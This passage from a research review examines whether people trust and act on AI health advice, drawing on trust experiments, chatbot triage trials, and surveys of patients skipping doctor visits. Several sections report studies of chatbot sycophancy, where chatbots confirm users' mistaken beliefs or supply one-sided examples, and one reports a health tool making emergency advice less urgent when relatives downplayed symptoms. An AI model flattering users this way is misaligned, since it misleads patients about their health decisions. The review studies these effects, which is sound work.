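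Average trust was 65.7 for AI alone and 76.9 for AI with a dermatologist. Intentions after a high-risk result differed less than that gap might suggest. Combining the concerned and curious groups, 90% of participants said they would make a doctor's appointment within a week if the result came from AI alone, compared with 94% if a dermatologist was involved. The figures for making an appointment the same day were 58% and 66%. The dermatologist made more difference after a low-risk result, when 45% were content to watch the mole or do nothing if AI alone had assessed it, compared with 57% if a dermatologist had checked it.

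The trial also provides weak evidence about prior beliefs. With AI alone, 7.3% of participants in the concerned group would have put off or skipped an appointment after a high-risk result, compared with 12.0% in the curious group. Participants primed to worry were readier to act on a worrying answer, as one would expect if people follow advice more readily when it matches their beliefs. However, the participants were only imagining their concern, and about nine in ten in each group would have gone within a week.

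Swain and colleagues calculated that trust fully explained the dermatologist's effect on intentions. This is weaker evidence than the comparison itself, because participants answered the trust and intention questions one after the other and may have kept their answers consistent. Participants also saw both kinds of result, which could have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be for a real user. The app assessed photographs, so no participant had a conversation with it.

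Involving a doctor raised trust in the Dutch trial, while mixed answers did worse than human-only ones in the earlier research. Swain and colleagues had no dermatologist-only condition, so the two sets of results are compatible if people trust a doctor most, a doctor with AI somewhat less and AI alone least. Their paper cites another 2024 experiment, by Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter, that found this order.

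### Why people trust AI answers when they don't know the source

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. The team, based mainly at MIT, took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model now several generations old, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

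In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or from AI, and did no better than chance. In the second, 96 other people rated answers without knowing the source. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the doctors' answers averaged 3.85, the inaccurate AI answers 4.06 and the accurate AI answers 4.26. Only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors'. Participants also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice. Those ratings averaged 3.68 for the doctors' answers, 3.85 for the inaccurate AI answers and 4.00 for the accurate ones, and did not differ significantly.

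People trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. The averages leaned towards the AI answers, but the difference wasn't clear. "Inaccurate" is a strong word for some of these answers, because an answer was classed as low-accuracy even if three physicians answered "maybe" and one answered "yes". Others had real problems. When one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, GPT-3 said the surgery might help, while the doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube.

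The HealthTap doctors typed short replies to strangers, sometimes with spelling mistakes, and participants found these replies harder to understand than GPT-3's. A doctor who knows the patient and can explain things face to face would probably do better.

The AI label and the AI text have separate effects, which resolves most of the apparent conflict. Without a label, people can judge only the writing, and AI writing is clear and fluent. When researchers keep the writing the same and change only the label, answers attributed to AI do worse. Shekar and colleagues showed both effects in one paper. In their third experiment, 100 people read the same kinds of answers labelled "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The label made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. With only about 33 people per label,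 the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

Both effects apply to a chatbot user, since she reads fluent text and knows that a machine wrote it. They may be similar in size. In the second experiment, accurate AI answers scored 0.41 higher than doctors' answers on a five-point scale, or about 10 points out of 100, and adding a dermatologist to the Dutch app made a difference of about 11 points. This rough comparison spans different people and tasks, but it suggests that neither "people distrust AI" nor "people trust AI more than doctors" is a safe summary. Real users have also chosen to ask a chatbot, so the AI label may put them off less than it does volunteers assigned to one by a researcher.

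In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts, two true and two false. Each person saw all four in one format, either as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or forum posts. One false text claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need drugs, which is close to what the statin patient would like to hear about cholesterol.

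Format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true texts, which averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. False texts averaged 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as chatbot conversations and 2.83 as forum posts. People still leaned towards doubting the false texts in every format, but the gap between true and false was about half as large for chatbot conversations as for articles. A conversational style may make people less skeptical, though the forum version also showed a username that suggested health expertise. Frequent chatbot users were no better or worse than others at spotting the false texts. Most participants were young women and all of them saw static images, so an older patient in a live conversation might react differently.

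### What people achieve with a chatbot's help

These experiments measured how people rated answers that researchers had chosen. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues let people hold their own conversations and checked whether they reached the right conclusion. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

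Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four others had listed the conditions a patient in that situation should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, most often the National Health Service's.

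Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

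| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some information never got from the person to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. In another pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. The model told the person who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other, who hadn't mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room.

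The second loss, between the model's reply and the person's answer, was larger. The last two rows of the table imply that, with every model, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition in at least 47% of the conversations that had mentioned one. One reason is that the right condition seldom came up alone. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random.

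Some people may have rejected a chatbot's correct suggestion, but others may have forgotten it or not recognized it as the important one, so the results don't show that people distrusted the chatbots. Two participants in the close reading justified their choices as if the chatbot were a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident". Others asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. After the task, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes, although the model hadn't helped them do any better.

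Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another language model playing the participant. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. These results are another reason to be cautious about the simulated patients in the sycophancy tests.

The three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, but it is unclear whether that has closed the gap. Better models may ask about symptoms that users leave out, but users would still have to pick out the right suggestion. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases without human users. The best score was 74%, and newer versions were no better overall at choosing the level of care.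 *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to become less urgent when the case description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

A larger Chinese trial could show more about how people combine a chatbot's advice with their own judgement. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed the diagnosis and the level of care, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answered again. The first guess makes it possible to distinguish people who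 ignored the chatbot from people who had never had a view, which Bean and colleagues couldn't do because they didn't ask for one. AI Analytics' copy of the registration lists the trial as completed in July 2025, but the results don't appear to be out yet.

A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences is still recruiting participants to test a structured chatbot interface. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes the interface, which is meant to deal with incomplete symptom reports and misunderstood advice.

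### Acting on half-trusted advice

Raynes and Maese report that only 4% of recent users in the Gallup survey said they strongly trusted AI health information, but 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of it. Even if everyone in the 4% had skipped a visit, about seven in ten of the people who skipped one did so without strong trust.

Trust in a particular answer matters. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, asked 385 UK adults to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care in a medical scenario. Participants then saw advice from OpenAI's o3 model and could choose again. Only 146 had initially disagreed with the AI, so the advice confirmed what most participants already thought.

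Among the 146 participants, the correlation between trusting the advice and switching to it was 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation in switching. That figure may be too high, because participants rated their trust after making the second choice, and those who had just switched had a reason to say the advice was good. People's general tendency to trust technology was almost unrelated to switching (correlation 0.07).

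Some people act on a chatbot's advice without much trust in it because they can't afford or get access to a healthcare provider. Raynes and Maese found that 14% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% gave cost as a reason, compared with 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. These patients may be comparing the chatbot's advice with no advice at all.

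Patients can also reasonably act on advice that might well be wrong. Suppose a chatbot says that a rash will clear up by itself, and the patient thinks there is a 30% chance it is wrong. A visit would cost her $100 in fees and lost time, and a mistake would mean an extra week of itching, which she would pay $200 to avoid. The expected cost of staying home is $60 (30% of $200), which is less than the cost of a visit, so she stays home. If the mistake could be a missed melanoma, a 30% chance of error would be far too high. The Dutch results fit this reasoning, since nine in ten people would have seen a doctor within a week of an alarming result from AI alone, while a third would have done so even after a reassuring one.

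Patients need less trust in a chatbot to act on advice that matches their beliefs, because they are already inclined to do what it recommends. A patient who suspects that statins are making her muscles ache could take a chatbot's agreement as permission to stop taking them for a few weeks. If her muscles then feel better, she may credit the chatbot, but she won't notice any rise in her cholesterol until she has a blood test.

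## How much agreement with a prior belief adds

To measure how much agreement adds, a researcher would ask patients what they believe, randomly give them advice that agrees or disagrees with that belief, and compare how many accept each kind. Both kinds would have to be equally good, since people may prefer better advice whatever they believe. The closest experiments each lack some part of this design.

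In *What's the Difference?* (2026), mental-health professionals and students recorded their own diagnosis of a written case before seeing a mock AI recommendation about it. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. But they were judging someone else's case, and many had clinical training, so patients with views about their own medication might react differently.

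### Advice that fits common sense

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. The researchers had 1,502 US adults from the general public read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. They randomly told participants that the advice came from a human nurse writing through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They also randomly varied whether the advice was intuitive (it fitted common expectations) or counterintuitive but, in the researchers' judgement, accurate.

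In the low-risk scenario, the person wanted to lower their cholesterol. The intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice was to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. In the high-risk scenario, the person had chest discomfort. The intuitive advice was to seek emergency care immediately, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

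Participants rated whether the person should take the advice, from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). Intuitive advice averaged 3.40 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, so people leaned toward accepting both. The gap was larger in the high-risk scenario (0.41) than in the low-risk one (0.16), but similar across all three sources of advice. People's preference for advice that sounds right therefore seems no stronger when the advice comes from a chatbot.

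Advice from the human nurse averaged 3.36 on the same scale, compared with 3.22 for ChatGPT and 3.20 for the AI nurse, so whether the advice sounded right mattered about twice as much as whether a human gave it. The two mattered about equally on a separate five-point credibility rating, where intuitive advice scored 0.34 points higher than counterintuitive advice and the human nurse scored 0.32 to 0.40 points higher than the AI sources.

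These results are weaker evidence about prior beliefs than they appear, because Landrum and colleagues decided which advice was intuitive without asking participants what they expected. Someone on a low-carbohydrate diet might have found the "counterintuitive" cholesterol advice intuitive. Including such people would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of agreement.

The gap in the high-risk scenario is probably too large, because the intuitive advice was also the cautious advice. A participant with no view about chest pain could still prefer the emergency room, since an unnecessary trip does far less harm than an untreated heart attack. The low-risk gap of 0.16 is therefore the better measure of how much agreement with a prior belief adds. The statin patient's belief conflicts with caution, because the advice she would like to hear is the riskier advice.

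A third scenario, about whether to freeze one's eggs, came closer to testing each person's own beliefs. Landrum and colleagues wrote neutral, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning versions of the advice, and they knew how participants voted. If agreement mattered, Republicans should have rated the conservative version relatively higher and Democrats the liberal one. Neither the credibility ratings nor the ratings of whether to take the advice differed significantly in this way. The test was weak because most participants noticed no political slant in any version, and how people vote is a poor guide to what they think about freezing eggs.

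### Whether medical skeptics prefer AI

The same experiment measured medical skepticism, which is doubt about the need for professional care combined with confidence in managing one's own health. Participants rated four statements, including "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". The statin patient would probably score high.

More skeptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (correlation 0.18), but skepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings. The correlations for the human nurse (−0.08) and ChatGPT (−0.04) were not distinguishable from zero. The ratings covered each source's competence, not whether anyone should follow its advice.

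Landrum and colleagues suggest that skeptics may like AI because it is outside the medical profession and lets them feel that they worked out the answer themselves. Both reasons apply at least as well to ChatGPT, but skeptics did not favor it in the same way. The finding is weak evidence that skeptics trust chatbots more than other people do, because the AI nurse was an invented product and ChatGPT is what patients actually use.

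### Advice that fits local custom

Some beliefs about treatment come from what local doctors usually prescribe. In Bangalore, India, doctors often give antibiotics, antidiarrheal drugs and injections that guidelines advise against. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a large campus there pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in a pair made the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in the guidelines and the other recommended the customary treatment, such as antibiotics for the cold.

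Overall, 54% of the 100 participants preferred the customary chatbot, meaning they chose its advice in at least two of the three cases. In a sample of that size, this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, although the paper's abstract describes it as a majority rejecting guideline advice. Preferences differed much more clearly by education, with 72% of people with no more than a grade 12 education preferring the customary chatbot, compared with 36% of those with a degree.

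Participants' explanations drew heavily on experience. One said, "My doctor always gives antibiotics for fever", and another objected that "we can take rest by ourselves". Only two people mentioned that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Some also described the chatbot that recommended the customary treatment as smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were otherwise equivalent. Agreement about the treatment seems to have improved these participants' opinion of the chatbot as well.

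Raghunath and colleagues then showed a separate group of 100 people the same customary advice alongside guideline advice with a short explanation. The explanation for the cold was that the recommended treatment was preferable to antibiotics, which treat bacterial infections. This time, 85% preferred the guideline chatbot and 15% the customary one. Because one or two sentences made such a difference, beliefs about treatment are probably less fixed than people's own explanations suggested.

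A chatbot talking to a real patient may not do as well. Participants saw the two recommendations side by side, and the explanation told them what was wrong with the alternative. None of them was ill or had to go back to a doctor who had prescribed antibiotics. As in the American experiment, the researchers also inferred participants' beliefs from what was common locally instead of measuring them.

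### When favoring agreement is reasonable

People judged health websites similarly before chatbots existed. In *What do Web-Use Skill Differences Imply for Online Health Information Searches?*, less-skilled users compared what they found with their own opinions in 21 of 30 searches that required them to draw a conclusion. Some trusted a site because "my opinion is reflected here". An unbiased person would also give more credit to a source that agreed with them, so this is not necessarily confirmation bias, though it looks like it.

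Suppose the statin patient is 80% sure that the tablets cause her muscle pain, and she asks a chatbot she knows little about. She thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is well informed, and right about such questions 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

A well-informed chatbot would agree with her 74% of the time, because both would be right 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both would be wrong 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). A useless one would agree 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, her confidence that the chatbot is well informed should rise from 50% to 60% if it agrees (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50)) and fall to 34% if it disagrees.

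Her belief about the tablets should change too. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chatbot is right 70% of the time. If it agrees with her, her belief should rise from 80% to 90%:

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

If the chatbot disagrees, her belief should fall to 63%. Disagreement would change her belief more than agreement would, even though she would rightly find a chatbot that contradicted her less credible. So a credibility gap like the one Landrum and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that people are biased.

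The same reasoning misleads people whose starting belief is wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a novice who misunderstood why a model was failing in a machine-learning exercise. The novice ignored a chatbot's correct explanation and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

### When the chatbot echoes the user

The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's answer doesn't depend on what the patient thinks. If it agrees with whatever she says, its agreement is not evidence, and her confidence should stay at 80%. Most real chatbots are somewhere between these two cases. The table shows how confident she should be if the chatbot repeats her view some of the time and otherwise answers as in the example.

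| How often the chatbot echoes her | Her belief if it agrees | Her belief if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 90% | 63% |
| One time in ten | 89% | 63% |
| Half the time | 84% | 63% |
| Always | 80% | It never disagrees |

Researchers have measured sycophancy rates in current free chatbots that are closer to one in ten than one in two. At those rates, a chatbot's agreement is still almost as strong evidence as agreement from an honest source. The greater danger is counting agreement from several sycophantic chatbots as separate evidence. If the patient asked three chatbots that always agreed with her and treated them as independent and honest, she would end up 98% sure without having learned anything.

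Batista and Griffiths (2026) model this in general terms in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a person tells a chatbot a hypothesis, h\*, and the chatbot replies with examples. An honest chatbot draws each example d from the world as it is, p(d | truth), while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true, p(d | h\*). A person who mistakes sycophantic examples for honest ones becomes steadily more certain of h\*, whether or not it is true. The average belief across many such people gets no closer to the truth. Nobody in the model has confirmation bias, so even a perfectly rational patient could be misled if she didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples.

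They tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence, and received another sequence from a chatbot. Many people guess a narrower rule in this kind of puzzle, such as "even numbers going up by two", and an example like 8-10-12 seems to prove them right.

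With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead gave random even numbers from a fixed list, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random-list group than in any other, which makes the comparison less exact but can't explain differences this large.

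A statin patient would be in a similar position if she asked for experiences of people whose muscles recovered after they stopped their tablets. Every story could be true, but the stories would leave out people who stopped and felt no different. An important difference is that the participant in the number puzzle could learn only from the examples, whereas a patient who asks about statins can also receive facts she didn't know, including ones that count against her belief.

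### What agreeable chatbots do to decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether those facts outweigh the flattery. They gave each of 1,510 US adults ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes.

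The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the participant's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

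Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. With this version, 77% of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore influenced decisions, but only by canceling the chatbot's moderating effect. Even this version didn't drive people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

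This is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot doesn't inevitably push people to extremes, but it is weaker evidence about patients. None of the 30 tasks concerned the participant's own treatment, and the only health task was about how much society should pay to cure a disease affecting 100 people. Participants had probably never thought about most of the tasks, whereas the statin patient may have been reading about side effects for months. People who used AI less than weekly also moved less toward the other side, which matters because older patients use chatbots less.

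Other experiments on sycophancy have found worse effects, but they usually compare a very agreeable chatbot with a more critical one rather than with no chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on personal conflicts, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which talking to sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that work.

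Agreement may also influence whom people ask next time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none, for three weeks. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. This seems to have been mainly because people in the sycophantic group felt understood, since they hadn't become more certain of their views. The effect was small, but a patient who feels her doctor never listens might be more susceptible to it.

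### When the chatbot contradicts the patient

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that chatbots can weaken even firmly held beliefs by contradicting them, which suggests that people don't mainly accept what they already believe. In two experiments, 2,193 US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it, which averaged about 81 out of 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory, using evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it.

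Confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. The chatbot reduced confidence about as much when the researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them. When they told it to persuade without facts or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Confidence also fell among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview, by 8.0 points on average across the versions that used evidence.

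The same results show that most people who leaned toward believing the theory did not switch to leaning against it. In the second experiment, 23% of them switched, compared with 1.5% of those who had the unrelated conversation. If a patient's decision depended on which way she leaned, a chatbot this persuasive would still leave most patients' decisions unchanged.

These conversations don't seem to need the AI label to work. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the chatbot did equally well whether participants thought it was an AI tool or a human expert. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* argues that health chatbots succeed despite being labeled as AI.

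Some health beliefs are harder to change than others. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after talking to ChatGPT, but beliefs about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines did not shift. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that average misconceptions about the flu vaccine among 149 US students fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale after they used ChatGPT. These students had few misconceptions to begin with, and the study had no comparison group.

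The strongest evidence on how long such changes last comes from a trial of chatbots that encouraged parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and the UK, who initially put their chance of vaccinating at 28 out of 100 on average. A three-minute conversation raised this by 7.1 to 10.3 points more than no message did. Official health leaflets did at least as well. By day 45 the chatbots' effect had gone, while parents who had read the leaflets were still 7.4 points above those who had received no message.

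The published version, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), covers 1,297 parents and reaches the same conclusion about day 45. At day 15, the preprint found no remaining effect of either chatbot, but ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that one still had some effect in the published results. In both versions, neither the chatbots nor the leaflets increased the number of parents who said they had vaccinated their child.

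A longer intervention in China did change behavior. Hou et al. (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents of middle school girls access to a chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. Some of the parents who acted may have already favored the vaccine and needed only information or a reminder, so the result shows that a chatbot can lead to action, but not necessarily that it can overcome a contrary belief.

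None of these trials included a chatbot that agreed with the participants' mistaken beliefs, so they can't show how much more readily people would have accepted its advice. They do show that good evidence can partly overcome a patient's prior belief, at least for a while.

### An estimate of the added acceptance

The best available numbers still come from Landrum and colleagues. Converting their two ratings to a common scale from 0 to 100 gives these gaps between intuitive and counterintuitive advice:

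| Rating | Low-risk scenario | High-risk scenario | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How credible the advice is | 5 points | 12 points | 8.5 points |
| Whether the person should take it | 5 points | 14 points | 9 points |

The low-risk figure of 5 points is a reasonable lower bound, though the egg-freezing scenario means the true effect could be smaller. The upper bound should account for participants whose expectations differed from what the researchers assumed. If one in five found the "counterintuitive" advice more natural, their ratings would cancel out those of another fifth, and the measured gap would be only 60% of the true one. The 9-point average would then correspond to a true gap of about 15 points. A plausible range for the added acceptance is therefore 5 to 15 points out of 100.

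The effect could be larger for some patients. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* reports that confirmation bias may be stronger for pseudoscientific beliefs and vaccine skepticism, and among people who are certain of their own expertise. The effect could also be much smaller where a chatbot explains why the unwelcome advice is better, as in Bangalore.

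To convert points on the rating scale into percentages of patients, I assume that opinions about taking the advice follow a bell curve, with the spread that Landrum and colleagues found in the egg-freezing scenario. If half of patients would accept advice that contradicted their beliefs, about 8 to 22 more in every 100 would accept equally good advice that agreed with their beliefs. If 90% would accept the contradictory advice, the increase would be only about 3 to 7 in 100.

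These figures cover how credible people find advice and whether they think a fictional patient should take it. They don't cover what people intend to do themselves, or what they do. They also compare advice that matches a prior belief with advice that contradicts it, rather than with no advice.

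## From accepting advice to acting on it

In polls of people who ask AI about their health, the share who then act ranges from 14% to 81%. The range is wide because pollsters asked about different actions, from skipping a visit to looking up more information. They also rarely asked what the chatbot had recommended, so a patient who saw her doctor after using a chatbot may have been following its advice or ignoring it.

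### What users say they did

In a KFF survey, 42% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year had not later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Not all of them were choosing a chatbot's word over a doctor's, since some will have asked what a term on a lab report meant and others had no doctor to go to. Among users under 30, who were the least likely to follow up, 38% said lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason they turned to AI. People also skipped follow-up before they used chatbots for health questions. Yun and Bickmore, in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite a 2013 US survey in which 35% of people who had diagnosed themselves online did not check the result with a clinician.

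Gallup asked a narrower question, whether people had skipped a visit because of what AI told them. In the past 30 days, 14% of recent users had. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) adds that 84% "still saw a healthcare provider", but this seems to misread the "no" answers to the same question. People who didn't need a doctor that month would also have answered "no".

The survey in Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* comes closer to the statin patient's situation. Rock Health, which invests in digital health companies, asked AI users what they had done after consulting a chatbot, and 18% said they had adjusted their medication. Some of them may have done so on a doctor's orders, since 40% of users had also consulted a provider. Health Populi's *Consumer adoption of AI for health and self care* (2026) reports from the same survey that 22% had made or changed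 an appointment and 26% had advised someone else, so a chatbot's advice can also reach people who didn't ask for it.

The highest figure for acting without a doctor comes from eHealth, a company that sells health insurance. In its *Half of Americans Say They Turn to AI for Medical Advice* (2026), 63% of insured people who had used AI for medical advice had acted on it without consulting a doctor. The figure is probably so high mainly because it covers any action at all, even drinking more water because a chatbot suggested it. The sample may also have leaned toward keen AI users, since 49% had asked AI for medical advice, well above the share in independent polls. eHealth also had a commercial reason to publish a striking number about people managing healthcare on their own.

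| Source | Sample | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, Feb–Mar 2026 | 407 who had used AI for physical health in the past year | Following up with a doctor or other provider afterwards | 58% did, 42% did not |
| West Health-Gallup | 5,660 US adults, Oct–Dec 2025 | 2,407 who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | Not seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of AI information or advice | 14% |
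| Rock Health | 8,000 US adults, Dec 2025 | The 32% who had ever used a chatbot for health information | Actions taken after using the chatbot | 81% took at least one, 32% tried a new health behavior, 18% adjusted medication |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 1,919 who use chatbots | Ever using them "to help decide whether to go to a doctor" or other provider | 29% |
| eHealth | More than 1,000 US adults, May 2026 | The 49% of insured people who had used AI for medical advice | Acting on the guidance without consulting a doctor | 63% |
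| Yun and Bickmore | 297 online survey workers in several countries, May 2024 | 63 who had used chatbots for health in the past year | Following the information or advice | 48% |

Pew's figure measures a reason people ask a chatbot, so it shows only that many people are open to letting one influence the decision. Kikuchi and colleagues put the same group at 15% of all adults. The May date for eHealth comes from EMARKETER's *Nearly Three-Quarters of AI Health Users Make Medical Care Decisions* (2026).

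Yun and Bickmore also found that more people said they had followed advice from health websites (65%), search engines (63%) and health forums (58%) than from chatbots (48%). This is weak evidence that people are more cautious with chatbots. With so few chatbot users, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The question also covered a whole year, so someone who searched the web every week had many more chances to follow at least one piece of advice than someone who had tried a chatbot twice.

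### Nine million or 14 million

News reports have converted Gallup's 14% to both 9 million and 14 million Americans. Gallup's figure is 14 million, which Raynes and Maese describe as a projection to the entire adult population. The 9 million almost certainly comes from taking 14% of the 66 million people Gallup estimates have used AI for health.

The 14% applies to a different group, the people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. If 14 million people are 14% of that group, the whole group is about 100 million people, or 38% of US adults. Two other Gallup figures support this. Answers on West Health-Gallup's list of health topics imply that about 40% of adults were recent users, and 2,407 of the 5,660 people surveyed, or 43% before weighting, answered the question about skipped visits. So 14 million is the right figure, and about one adult in 19 skipped a visit within a month.

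### What callers to health helplines did

Telephone triage services offer better evidence of whether patients act on advice. A patient calls, describes the problem to a nurse or trained operator, and is told whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor or stay home. Researchers can then compare the advice with records of what the caller did. Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher pooled such studies in a 2012 review and found that 62% of callers complied on average, with lower rates for advice to see a general practitioner. Some callers didn't comply because they had planned to do something else before they rang. This is some of the best evidence that prior beliefs affect what people do as well as what they say.

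In 2017, Tran and colleagues linked calls to an Australian helpline by people aged 45 and over to hospital and medical claims records. Roughly two-thirds of callers followed advice to go to an emergency department or see a doctor, and roughly three-quarters followed self-care advice. The self-care figure calls for caution because, in records like these, following such advice means little more than having no recorded visit. Callers who would have stayed home anyway count as compliant, as do those who stayed home but ignored every instruction about what to do there.

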